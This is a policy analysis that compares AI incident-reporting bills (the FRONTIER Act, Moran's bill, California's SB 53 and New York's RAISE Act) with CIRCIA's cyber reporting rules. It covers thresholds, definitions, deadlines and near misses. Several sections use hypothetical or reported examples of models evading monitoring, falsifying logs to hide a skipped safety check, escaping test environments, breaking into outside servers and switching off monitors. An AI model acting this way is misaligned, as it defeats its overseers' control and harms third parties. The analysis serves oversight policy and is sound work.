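Moran's bill has the better principle of covering a company whose substantial modification brings a model up to one of the Secretary's thresholds. But the clause applies to modifications of a "covered model", one the Secretary has already designated. It may therefore miss a company that makes an undesignated model dangerous, the case where the clause would be most useful. Replacing "covered model" with "model" there would fix this.

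### People who see the incident first

An outside evaluator testing the model, a cloud company running it on its servers, or a deployer (a business that has built a product on the model) may notice that something has gone wrong before the developer does. But both bills require only developers to report incidents.

This is less of a problem under CIRCIA because it covers so many organizations. If attackers get into a hospital's systems through its cloud provider, the hospital must report the intrusion, and the provider will often be a covered entity too. The 2024 proposal would also cover some AI companies, because it includes any company in the 16 sectors that knowingly supplies software or services to the federal government. But CIRCIA covers only cyber incidents, so even a covered cloud company might have no duty to report that a customer's model was evading its developer's controls.

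Making every deployer report would recreate CIRCIA's problem of scale, since far more companies use frontier models than train them. Many deployers would also be unable to tell a serious incident from an ordinary malfunction. CIRCIA places a lighter duty on firms that knowingly pay a ransom on a victim's behalf, requiring them to advise the victim of its duty to report the payment. An AI law could similarly require evaluators and cloud hosts to notify the developer of signs of a critical safety incident. A developer that had been notified would find it hard to claim that it had not known.

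Notifying the developer achieves little if the developer disagrees or keeps quiet, so outsiders also need a way to reach the government directly. The FRONTIER Act's public reporting channel provides one, but the Under Secretary "may" review these reports and is not required to. That discretion makes sense for a channel open to everyone. Reports from evaluators and cloud hosts are likely to be fewer and better informed, so Congress could require the Under Secretary to read them.

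### A number in the statute or a threshold set by rule

A threshold of 10^26 operations measures danger only indirectly, and it will become less accurate. As computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the leading developers will cross it. As training methods improve, models below it will gain abilities that once required more computation. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, and the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the computation that went into the larger model.

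The bill deals only with the first problem. The Under Secretary could issue regulations raising the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, and would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. Only Congress could lower them. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the computation threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do.

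If an agency could only raise the threshold, companies below it could be sure that the agency would not extend the law to them. Congress would also avoid another argument over whether an agency had covered more companies than Congress intended. But the agency could not require reports from the developer of a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

Moran's approach could keep up with the technology, but, like CIRCIA, it requires no reporting until a rule is in place. The 180-day deadline does not guarantee a prompt rule, since CISA has already missed a much longer deadline, and the bill sets no default threshold for the meantime. If the Secretary chose to designate models by name, each new model might also need a new regulation, and developers can release several models in a year.

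A better design would set a numerical threshold in the statute, so that the largest developers are covered from the start, and let the agency raise or lower it. The agency should also be able to designate a developer below the threshold if the agency publishes evidence that one of the developer's models presents a catastrophic risk. This gives the agency more discretion than the FRONTIER Act does, but a mistaken designation would burden only one company, which could contest it, while a mistake in CISA's criteria could affect thousands.

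## Defining a reportable incident

A reporting law must define who has to report and how serious an incident must be before they do. Congress partly set this threshold for CIRCIA by removing events that only put a system in imminent danger from the government's general definition of an incident. A cyber incident therefore counts under CIRCIA only if, without lawful authority, it "actually jeopardizes" a system or the information on it.

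### The 2024 proposal's test

Congress also set minimum requirements for how serious a reportable incident must be. CISA may raise that bar but may not lower it, and its 2024 proposal stays close to the minimum. An incident would be "substantial", and therefore reportable, if it led to any one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone has seen, altered or cut off access to a system or its data;
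- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of the organization's operations;
- a disruption of the organization's ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorized access that came through a cloud provider, another outside company that manages its systems or holds its data, or a compromised product in its supply chain.

In two of CISA's examples, malicious software reaches a company's computers. In the first, a tampered update downloads automatically and gives an intruder access to business systems. The company would have to report this even if it knew of no stolen data. In the second, antivirus software quarantines the program before it can run, and the company would not have to report it.

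CISA set no numerical thresholds for "substantial" or "serious". Both depend on circumstances such as how long an outage lasts and how sensitive the data is. A website that goes down for a few minutes would not normally count, but it might if the company's business is webmail.

The other two results have no such adjective. For disruptions, CISA said it would still require "some level of significance", because the whole definition concerns substantial incidents. For access through a supplier, it deliberately kept the threshold low, because an attack on one supplier can matter to the country even if it does little harm to each customer, and CISA wants to know how far the attack has spread. Examples include the attacks on SolarWinds and on Kaseya, which managed other companies' systems.

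The proposal excludes three kinds of events. The first is lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant. The second is a threat to disrupt a system unless a ransom is paid, if no disruption follows, though the separate duty to report ransom payments would still apply. The third, which matters most for AI, is an incident caused in good faith at the request of the system's owner. For example, if a company hires people to attack its systems to find weaknesses and they accidentally cause an outage, nobody has to report it.

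CISA rejected two other ways to narrow the definition. Some commenters wanted it to cover only critical systems, but that would have required every company to decide in advance which of its systems were critical. Congress had also told CISA to consider how novel or sophisticated an attacker's methods were. CISA decided this should make no difference, since other companies need a warning about a crude method that works. The same reasoning applies to AI, because if a model gets past its controls through a common configuration error, other developers may have made the same error.

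### Too many reports or too few

The dispute over low-impact reports began before CISA had proposed a rule. When it asked for public advice in September 2022, many respondents warned that too many reports would bury the important ones. They suggested limiting the duty to confirmed incidents, to incidents that caused actual harm, to those that affected critical functions, or to those with malicious intent. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the power grid, warned that a narrow definition could leave CISA with an incomplete picture of the threat.

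CISA was more worried about getting too few reports than too many. It quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told senators after the SolarWinds attack that "the more dots you have, the more likely you are to see a pattern". Suppose an intruder uses one supplier's stolen password to get into 40 companies and does little damage at each. Each company sees a minor intrusion, and only someone with all 40 reports can see that they belong to one campaign. CISA accepted that additional reports would eventually become less useful, but it expected technology and a well-designed form to keep a large volume manageable.

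The dispute continued after the 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities* (2024) described the proposal as covering "any cyber incident that disrupts business". Infosecurity Magazine reports that many commenters wanted a narrower scope, and MeriTalk reports that they also asked for clearer definitions. CISA has said it was considering these comments, so the final rule may set a higher threshold for reporting.

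CISA's reply justifies a low bar for reporting access through a supplier, because small incidents of that kind are the most likely to belong to one campaign. It is a much weaker justification for collecting reports of ordinary disruptions. The law firm's description is a fair reading of the proposed text, since the word "significant" appears only in CISA's explanation and not in the definition that companies would have to follow. CISA could add the word to the definition and still get the reports it most needs.

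The argument about patterns is weaker for AI in one respect, because a developer that runs its own model can see small failures across millions of uses and may not need an agency to connect them. But the argument is stronger in another respect, because a developer can't see its competitors' logs. If models from three developers began to evade monitoring in the same way, each developer might treat its own case as an isolated oddity.

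CISA would receive many reports because its rule would cover many organizations. A federal AI rule would cover only a few frontier developers, but it could still produce too many reports because each developer may run its models millions of times a day. The number would depend almost entirely on what counts as one incident.

### What the AI laws and bills count

The FRONTIER Act, as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

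- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of such model";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception counts only outside a test designed to elicit it, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

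California's SB 53 has nearly the same list, but the text published by Counsel Stack adds a condition to two of the items. Theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control only if it causes either. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. Deception is therefore the only event on California's list that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

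The FRONTIER Act is right to drop the injury condition, because a warning about stolen weights is most useful before anyone has used them. Moran's bill, also drafted for the U.S. House, goes further and covers dangerous capabilities and some near misses.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes | Yes, and attempts with a credible prospect of success |
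| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes, but the term is undefined | Covers attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access |
| Deception of the developer | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a designed test | Same as SB 53 | Yes, with a narrower exception for tests |
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately |
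| Newly discovered dangerous capability | No | No | Yes |
| Near miss | No separate category | No separate category | If only luck prevented the harm |

The FRONTIER Act's reporting requirement may not cover serious harm that falls short of a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. On the most natural reading, such a risk has materialized only when harm on that scale has happened. If a user made a poison with a model's help and killed 20 people, the developer might not have to report it, provided the weights were secure and the model had done as the user asked without deceiving its developer. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, treats an incident as serious if it leads to one person's death. Congress could keep the high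 threshold for the bill's other duties but require developers to report any death or serious injury to which a model materially contributed through one of the dangers the bill lists, such as help with a weapon.

The words "single incident" cause a related problem. If the same fault in a model injured one person in each of 60 cities, the total would be above 50, but a developer could call it 60 small incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For a reporting duty, it makes sense to treat events with the same apparent cause as one incident and add up the harm. The developer would update its report as the count rises, so the agency could learn the scale of the problem from one report instead of 60.

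### Capabilities as incidents

Moran's bill would require a developer to report that a model "could materially enable or accelerate" attacks on important software or infrastructure, or the making of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The developer would have to report this even if nothing had gone wrong. The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is a duty to report a vulnerability before anyone has exploited it. Some cyber rules impose such a duty, but CISA concluded that CIRCIA's wording did not allow one.

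The case for including capabilities is that a report is much more useful before the first attack than after it, because the government has time to prepare. If a developer learns in testing that its model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations, agencies could start fixing those flaws before the model, or a competitor's equivalent, is widely available.

The FRONTIER Act covers capabilities only in its release reports and in large developers' summaries of internal risk. The summaries are normally due every three months, so a large developer that discovered an alarming capability just after sending one could wait nearly three months to report it. A smaller frontier developer sends no summaries and could wait until release.

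Moran's bill would close that gap, but its wording could produce many routine reports. A new model can usually do most of what the previous one could, so developers would probably have to report the same capability again with each new model, and the government would gain little from the repeated reports. Congress could require reports only for capabilities that the developer has not already reported or that have increased substantially.

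The clause on AI research, by contrast, is too narrow. It covers a model that can greatly speed up the development of advanced AI, but only if the model has shown this ability "when unprompted". Developers normally give a model instructions before it does research. Taken literally, the clause would exempt a model that automated most of its developer's research if employees had told it to do so. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix this, and the clause would still apply only when the developer knows of, or reasonably believes there are, serious implications for national security or public safety.

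### When a model is out of control

The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". The phrase could cover only cases where the developer can no longer stop the model, perhaps because the model has copied itself to a computer elsewhere, or it could cover any case where a model exceeds its permissions.

The difference in the number of reports could be enormous. For example, a developer's models might escape their test environments 200 times in one month. In 190 cases, the developer is testing whether the model will escape. In nine, the model escapes during other work but stays on the developer's own network. In the last, it breaks into another company's server before staff shut it down.

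The developer must report 200 events if every escape counts as a loss of control, but only 10 if designed tests are excluded. It must report one if the definition requires the model to reach someone else's system, and none if it requires that the developer be unable to stop the model. The broadest reading could also cover models in everyday use, such as a coding assistant that deletes a file its user told it to leave alone, which could add thousands more events.

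The bill's wording somewhat supports a broad reading. It excludes designed tests from the deception clause but not from the loss-of-control clause, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate. CISA argues similarly that Congress would have written "operational technology" in one clause of CIRCIA if it had meant that, because it used the term in the next. The bill also omits SB 53's requirement of death or injury, which suggests that a loss of control need not hurt anyone to be reportable.

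Exempting all designed tests would be the wrong way to fix this. CISA's exclusion for authorized attacks applies even when a cloud provider's test of its own systems knocks out its customers' systems. That is tolerable when people run the test within agreed limits, but a model under test may not stay within them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) went beyond their intended boundaries and got into outside systems. If the break-in in the example above had happened during a designed test, the exemption would have let it go unreported, though it was the event that most needed a report.

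Under a better definition, a loss of control could mean that a model gained access to a system without permission from the system's owner, or that the developer tried to stop the model and could not do so promptly. The developer's permission should count only for its own systems. An escape that stayed inside the test environment would not be reportable, and neither would the coding assistant's mistake, because the user had let the assistant into the system. The break-in would be reportable whatever the purpose of the test.

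### Which incidents must increase catastrophic risk

The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" at the end of the FRONTIER Act's list is better read as limiting only the deception item than as limiting every item. It sits inside the deception clause, and each of the other items is a complete sentence. SB 53 also gives theft and loss of control their own condition, which would make little sense if the phrase already applied to them. A developer might still argue that the phrase limits the whole list, and so not report the theft of an old model's weights on the ground that thieves could already get something as good elsewhere.

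The phrase is already hard to apply within the deception clause. Suppose a model falsifies a log so that a monitoring program will not detect that it skipped a safety check. One reading is that the deception itself demonstrates the increased risk, because a model that does this is more dangerous than its developer had thought. Most serious deception would then be reportable. Another reading is that the developer must report only if it can connect the falsified log to a greater chance of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would make almost no deception reportable. The developer would choose which reading to follow, at least until an agency or a court disagreed.

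The U.S. House of Representatives draft of Moran's bill avoids the problem by covering attempts to deceive operators or evade oversight whether or not they raise catastrophic risk. It exempts behavior that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, provided the model is "not in production deployment" and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. This limit is sensible if "the model" means the copy under test. But if it means the product, a company that tests a model already on the market would have to report each deception it provoked. Companies would then have more to report the more they tested, which might lead some to test less.

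The FRONTIER Act could adopt the more useful part of this exemption, the test of whether the behavior is likely to recur in real use. Applying that test still takes judgment, but a developer's engineers can judge recurrence better than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Incidents inside the company

Companies use their most capable models internally before they release them, so a law that excluded internal use would miss many of the earliest warnings. The FRONTIER Act is clearly meant to cover internal use. The U.S. House of Representatives draft requires each report to state whether the incident is associated with "internal utilization", and that requirement would have no purpose if internal incidents were not reportable.

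It is less certain that the bill covers incidents during training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, but the model qualifies as one only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model that subverted its developer's monitoring halfway through training might not have reached that threshold. The bill also limits its definition of a model to one "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce, and a developer could argue that a half-trained model is neither. On a narrow reading, the duty to report would begin only when training was nearly complete or when employees started to use the model. Adding "or is in training" to the definition of a frontier model, and exempting such models from the commerce condition, would remove the doubt and probably add few reports.

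### Near misses

CIRCIA excludes near misses. CISA acknowledged good policy reasons for including them but concluded that the statute required an actual impact. CISA says that blocked phishing emails and failed attempts to get into a system, for example, would not normally count. Large organizations face these constantly, so requiring them to report each one would be unworkable.

A near miss is harder to define in AI. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a near miss and an incident as an open problem. One event listed in the FRONTIER Act, the theft of a model's weights, is a near miss if the harm that matters is an attack with the model, but a completed incident if the harm is the loss of the weights. The bill lists theft, loss of control and deception without requiring any injury, so it already covers several events that the European Union's definition would leave out.

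Sources disagree about how much further to go. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the European Union, which requires reports only of serious incidents, with a later paper by Dixon and Frase that would make all incidents and near misses reportable. A broad reporting requirement could reveal harms that look trivial one at a time but are severe in total. It would also burden the companies and the agency, especially if people have to read every report. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, so there is little experience to help estimate how many there would be.

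Moran's bill offers a promising way to limit near-miss reporting. A developer would have to report a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as a third party's action, a user's incompetence or "other fortuity". The developer would have to report a case in which a user got past every safeguard and obtained instructions for a weapon but lacked the skill to follow them, but not one in which the last safeguard blocked the request. Similarly, CISA would not require a report about the quarantined program, because the defense worked.

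However, the test treats a safeguard that barely worked the same as one that worked easily. If two of a developer's three safeguards failed, the agency would want to know, even though the third held. The test also depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and the developer has an interest in guessing that its safeguards would have been enough.

AI agents make such guesses harder. A chatbot failure may consist of one question and one answer, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that an agent's failure can unfold over many steps as the agent reasons, uses software tools and draws on stored memory. The paper, compiled with input from 23 experts, concerns attacks on agents, though it notes that its way of describing them may also suit accidents. It recommends recording what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, how much autonomy it had and which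 tasks it passed to other agents. Without these records, a developer may be unable to tell whether a safeguard stopped the agent or the agent simply failed.

The same paper notes that harmful instructions can build up in an agent's memory so gradually that nobody notices for months. The European Union requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may not be long enough. A duty to report near misses would therefore achieve little for agents unless developers also had to keep the records needed to detect them.

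Congress could divide near misses by how they ended. A developer would individually report each case in which its safeguards failed and only luck prevented serious harm. When a later safeguard held, the developer would instead send periodic counts, grouped by which safeguards had failed. Large developers could include these counts in the summaries of internal risk that the FRONTIER Act already requires, if Congress extended those summaries to models in public use. The agency could notice a sudden rise in one category without reading thousands of separate reports, and would then have a reason to ask for details.

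## Setting the deadline and the moment it starts

A reporting deadline depends on how long the company has to report and which event starts that period. The choice of event can move the due date by weeks, so comparing laws only by the number of hours or days they allow can be misleading.

### When CIRCIA's deadlines start

CIRCIA gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the company "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred (U.S. Code, *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*). CISA cannot require a report sooner, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*. The final rule therefore can't change the 72 hours, but it can influence when they begin.

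The 2024 proposal does not define "reasonably believes", because CISA thought the moment a company forms that belief would depend on the facts. Under its guidance, a company that is locked out of its system and receives a ransom demand at the same time would have a reasonable belief immediately. In other cases, staff may first need to rule out harmless causes or see how far the damage extends. CISA expects this to take hours, not days, and expects technical experts, rather than executives, to reach the conclusion. The proposed rule would also require the company to begin this analysis as soon as reasonably practicable, so it could not delay the deadline by leaving a warning sign unexamined.

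Some commenters wanted the 72 hours to start only once a company had confirmed the incident. CISA refused, reasoning that "reasonable belief" is a much lower threshold than confirmation and that Congress would have written "confirmation" if it had meant that. A Defense Department rule sets a still lower threshold. It requires reports of activity that "may have" occurred, according to a commentary on JD Supra.

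The ransom deadline has a clearer starting event. CISA would count the 24 hours from when the company, or someone paying on its behalf, sends the money, not from when the attacker receives it. If the company uses a go-between, the 24 hours start with its transfer to the go-between. The company knows when it sent the money, so there is little to dispute.

An AI law could copy CIRCIA's rule on ransom payments by requiring a report within a day of any emergency shutdown of a model. The ransom rule does no harm if it discourages payments, but a shutdown rule may discourage developers from shutting down a model when they should. It is safer to start the deadline when the developer learns of the incident.

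### One incident, three due dates

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, an AI agent that a developer uses internally breaks into another company's server, and nobody notices. At 9 a.m. on 22 March, an engineer reading old logs finds a connection she can't explain. By 3 p.m. she has established that the agent logged in with a password nobody had given it. The developer investigates and confirms the break-in at 9 a.m. on 5 April. If the law treats the break-in as a reportable incident, the report's due date depends on which event starts the reporting period, as follows.

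| Starting event | When it happens | Due date with 72 hours | Due date with 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident occurred | 1 March | 4 March | 16 March |
| The developer reasonably believed it had occurred | 22 March | 25 March | 6 April |
| The developer discovered it, if that means confirming it | 5 April | 8 April | 20 April |

Counting the deadlines from when the incident occurs would give developers a strong reason to monitor their models closely, but in this case both deadlines would pass before anyone knew there was something to report.

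"Discovered" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. It could mean the engineer's first sight of the connection on 22 March or the confirmation on 5 April. A 15-day deadline counted from 22 March would expire on 6 April, two days before a 72-hour deadline counted from confirmation. A legislature that shortened its deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but let developers wait for confirmation could therefore get some reports later than before.

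Lawyers sometimes treat the terms as interchangeable. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* describes CIRCIA's deadline as 72 hours from "discovery", which is not the statute's word. The difference is small if discovery means the first sign of an incident, but a client who took it to mean confirmation could miss the deadline.

### The deadlines in the AI laws and bills

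| Law or bill | Deadline | Starting event | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or an alternative that is probably reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
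| Moran's bill | 7 days, or less if the Secretary requires | Knowing or reasonably believing that reportable activity has occurred | Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| FRONTIER Act, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |

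The reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft of the Great American AI Act to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, allowed two to 15 days depending on the kind of harm. A drafter should check the current text of both the code and Illinois's SB 315, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives no deadline for the Illinois bill.

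Accounts of New York's RAISE Act differ on what starts the 72-hour reporting deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes a clause with two 72-hour periods, the first running from "a determination" that an incident has occurred. The governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentions only the determination. The sponsor's statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which is probably the second starting event. The law works well if the 72 hours run from whichever event comes first, but if developers may choose the event, they can delay the report by delaying the determination.

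The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives draft, has the best starting event for ordinary reports. CIRCIA's deadline depends on what the company believes, whereas the Act's depends on the facts the developer has learned. Under the Act, the deadline would start even if an engineer saw the evidence but avoided drawing the obvious conclusion.

The bill's 24-hour deadline is less well drafted. It starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a developer could argue that the more urgent duty requires more certainty than the ordinary one. It also seems to be written for cases where the danger is apparent from the beginning. If a developer discovered a theft of weights on Monday and learned on Thursday that the thieves were about to use the model in an attack, the 24 hours would arguably have expired on Tuesday. California's version avoids this problem because its 24 hours start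 when the developer discovers the danger.

A second problem is that reports of the most dangerous incidents might not reach the right agencies. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour clause, which mentions only law enforcement. The sponsors probably meant developers to make both reports, but a developer could read these words to mean that the 24-hour report replaces the one to the Under Secretary. Congress should write "in addition to" instead. It should also let developers send the 24-hour report to a public health or other emergency agency, as California does, since the police may not be the right agency to handle an incident involving a pathogen.

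The 24-hour deadline also depends on danger to life, so it leaves out some irreversible harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act that found that neither developers nor agencies have a way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. Stolen weights are the clearest case, because the thieves can copy them within hours and the developer can't recall the copies. The 24-hour deadline should cover theft of weights even if no attack seems imminent.

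Moran's bill would require faster reports of any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but it lets the Secretary set the number of hours. The House draft also gives the Secretary 48 hours after receiving such a report to inform congressional leaders and certain committee chairs. The Secretary has 30 days for less urgent matters, but the clause refers to reports under "paragraph (2)", which in that subsection means supplemental reports. Read literally, the clause would require the Secretary to tell Congress about an update to an ordinary incident but not about the incident itself. This looks like a drafting error that a reference to subsection (b) would correct.

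### Speed and accuracy

CISA can warn other organizations in time only if reports arrive early. Early reports would also help when a model's weights are stolen, since cloud companies could look for copies on their servers, and when an AI agent has broken into other companies' systems, since those companies may not know. In these cases a week's delay could make the report nearly useless.

The argument for more time is that the people who understand the incident are also trying to contain it, and their first account may be wrong. CISA expects some early reports to be mistaken and, in response to commenters, plans to include questions for companies that later find the incident they reported did not meet the definition.

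A mistaken report could also lead the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and could last 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Developers would therefore have a reason to delay reporting until they were sure, even if the law required them to report sooner.

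A short first notice followed by a full report settles most of this conflict. The first notice need only state what seems to have happened, whether it is continuing, what the developer has done about it and whom to call. An engineer can write that in an hour. The agency can treat the first notice as a warning and wait for the full report before drawing conclusions about the cause.

California's report is already about as short as a first notice. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. California's 15-day deadline seems longer than this requires. New York requires the same four items within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Only the reasons the incident qualifies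 are likely to cause delay, because lawyers may want to review them, so a first notice could leave them out.

CIRCIA does not have a separate first notice. A company must complete every required field of the form, but CISA may accept "unknown at this time" or a similar answer for some of them. This gives the company much of the benefit of a two-stage system, though it must still work through the whole form during the emergency. New York's governor agreed to a similar allowance for incidents in which an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. The developer's report may then describe the limits of what the developer knows.

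For AI, a sensible deadline for a first notice is 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred, or 24 hours if the incident involves imminent danger to life or theft of model weights. Frontier developers are large enough to have someone available to write the notice. Allowing a short notice first and a full report later does not settle when a belief becomes reasonable, and it works only if the law also requires the developer to complete the full report.

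### Supplemental reports and when they stop

CIRCIA requires a company to update its report "promptly" if it pays a ransom after reporting the incident or if "substantial new or different information becomes available". CISA interprets "promptly" as without delay or as soon as possible. It would give the company 24 hours after a ransom payment but set no fixed number of days for new information.

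Under the 2024 proposal, new information would be substantial if it answered a required question that the company had left open. For example, if a company had written that it did not know which vulnerability the attackers used, it would have to report the vulnerability once it found out. New information would also be substantial if it showed that an earlier report was materially wrong or incomplete. CISA's examples include corrected information about the attackers' identity or methods, and significant new consequences. Minor technical corrections would not count, and a change in the extent of the damage would count only if the damage was larger by orders of magnitude.

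That last exception would be a mistake in an AI law. If a developer reported that its model had broken into two companies' systems and later found that it had broken into 15, the increase might not be large enough to require an update, even though the other 13 companies would need a warning. An AI law should require an update whenever the developer learns of another victim or affected system.

The duty to update continues until the company tells CISA that the incident "has concluded and has been fully mitigated and resolved". CISA would expect the company to have finished its investigation and fixed the root cause, such as by closing the vulnerability and removing the intruder's access. The company would not need to have repaired all the damage or completed a study of the lessons learned. If it later learns something substantial, its notice becomes void and the duty resumes.

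Under this arrangement, a company owes an update only when information becomes available, so one that stops investigating may never have to replace "unknown at this time" with an answer. This gap matters more when the company holds all the evidence, as an AI developer may. An AI law should set a date for the full report, perhaps 30 days after the first notice, by which the developer must answer the open questions or explain why it cannot.

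Except for Moran's bill, the AI texts are weaker than CIRCIA on updating reports. California allows developers to file amended reports but does not require it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set up a channel for amending reports, but no clause clearly requires developers to use it. Moran's bill requires supplemental reports of material information, including the steps the developer is taking to reduce the risk.

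None of them has an end point like CIRCIA's, which would be hard to apply to a model. A company can fix a vulnerability and check that the fix worked, but a developer may never learn why a model deceived it, and retraining may make the behavior rarer without removing it. If the duty lasted until the developer found the root cause, it might never end. It would be more practical to let the duty end once the developer has withdrawn the model, or has added safeguards and gone a set period without a recurrence.

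### What a developer knew, and when

Developers will often find incidents late. An agent can produce far more text than staff can read, and its actions may look normal until someone compares several logs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* examined 75 self-driving vehicle incidents in a database built mainly from news coverage and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. That delay measures how long public reports took rather than how long companies took to notice the incidents, so it is only a loose guide to how late frontier developers will find theirs.

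Starting the deadline when a developer learns of an incident is fair to developers that find incidents late, but it also gives them a reason not to look. Automated monitoring makes this problem worse. If a monitor flags a suspicious action and no employee opens the alert for a month, the developer could argue that it had not yet learned of the incident. Congress could copy the sentence in CISA's proposal that requires prompt analysis, and also require a person to review serious alerts within a fixed time, such as two days. The reporting period would then start no later than the end of that review.

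Staff may also disagree about what they have found. Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring program. One engineer thinks the agent was avoiding oversight, which would be misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Another thinks it was only clearing up unused processes and somebody had given it the wrong permissions, which would be a configuration error. They might argue for months, because no standard test would settle the matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that loss of control lacks agreed evaluation methods.

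The reporting deadline should not depend on settling why the model acted as it did. For a loss of control, the clock can start when the developer reasonably believes that the model did something such as enter a system without its owner's permission. The developer can list the cause as unknown and correct the report later. This is harder for the deception item in the FRONTIER Act, which applies only if the model used "deceptive techniques" to subvert controls. A developer that thought the cause was a configuration error could say it had no reasonable belief that deception occurred. The bill could require a first notice if deception is a plausible explanation and the developer has not ruled it out within 72 hours.

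Such a rule would produce some false alarms, and incidents may come in groups. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during ten evaluation runs. Setting a separate deadline for each case would not be useful. The deadline could run from the first case, and the developer could add related ones in updates, unless a later case was serious enough to need its own warning.

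Dangerous capabilities, which only Moran's bill makes reportable, need a different starting event. The bill gives developers seven days to report from when they know or reasonably believe that reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability does not occur on a particular day, and evidence of it builds up over weeks of testing. The developer could choose in advance a test result that would indicate the capability, and the seven days could start when a model first reached that result. A week is reasonable because staff may need to repeat the test and nobody has yet misused the model.

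When a model runs only inside the company, outsiders are unlikely to notice that a report is late, so the agency needs to know when the developer found the incident as well as when it happened. Moran's bill requires the discovery date and a description of the incident. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. In the invented example, the agency would see a break-in on 1 March and a report on 25 March, but could not tell from the report whether it was on time. The Under Secretary could add the discovery date by regulation, but Congress could do it with one line in the bill. Congress should also require the time of the first alert, because a developer can misjudge when its belief became reasonable, while the alert will usually have a timestamp.

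## Report contents, legal protection and enforcement

Congress did not leave the contents of a CIRCIA report entirely to the agency. The statute lists what CISA's rule must require companies to report about a covered cyber incident, so the 2024 proposal and the final rule both have to include:

- the affected systems and what they do;
- the estimated dates of the incident and its effect on operations;
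- the weaknesses the attackers exploited, their methods, and the defenses in place at the time;
- any identifying or contact information for the people the company reasonably believes are responsible;
- the kinds of information that an unauthorized person saw or took;
- the company's name and a contact.

A company must include each item only "to the extent applicable and available". A ransom report also covers the payment's date and amount, the ransom demand and the payment instructions.

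Commenters objected that these reports would collect sensitive information from victims. While intruders were still in its systems, a company might have to describe how they got in and which defenses had failed. Anyone who stole the report would learn the company's weaknesses, and writing it would leave staff less time for repairs.

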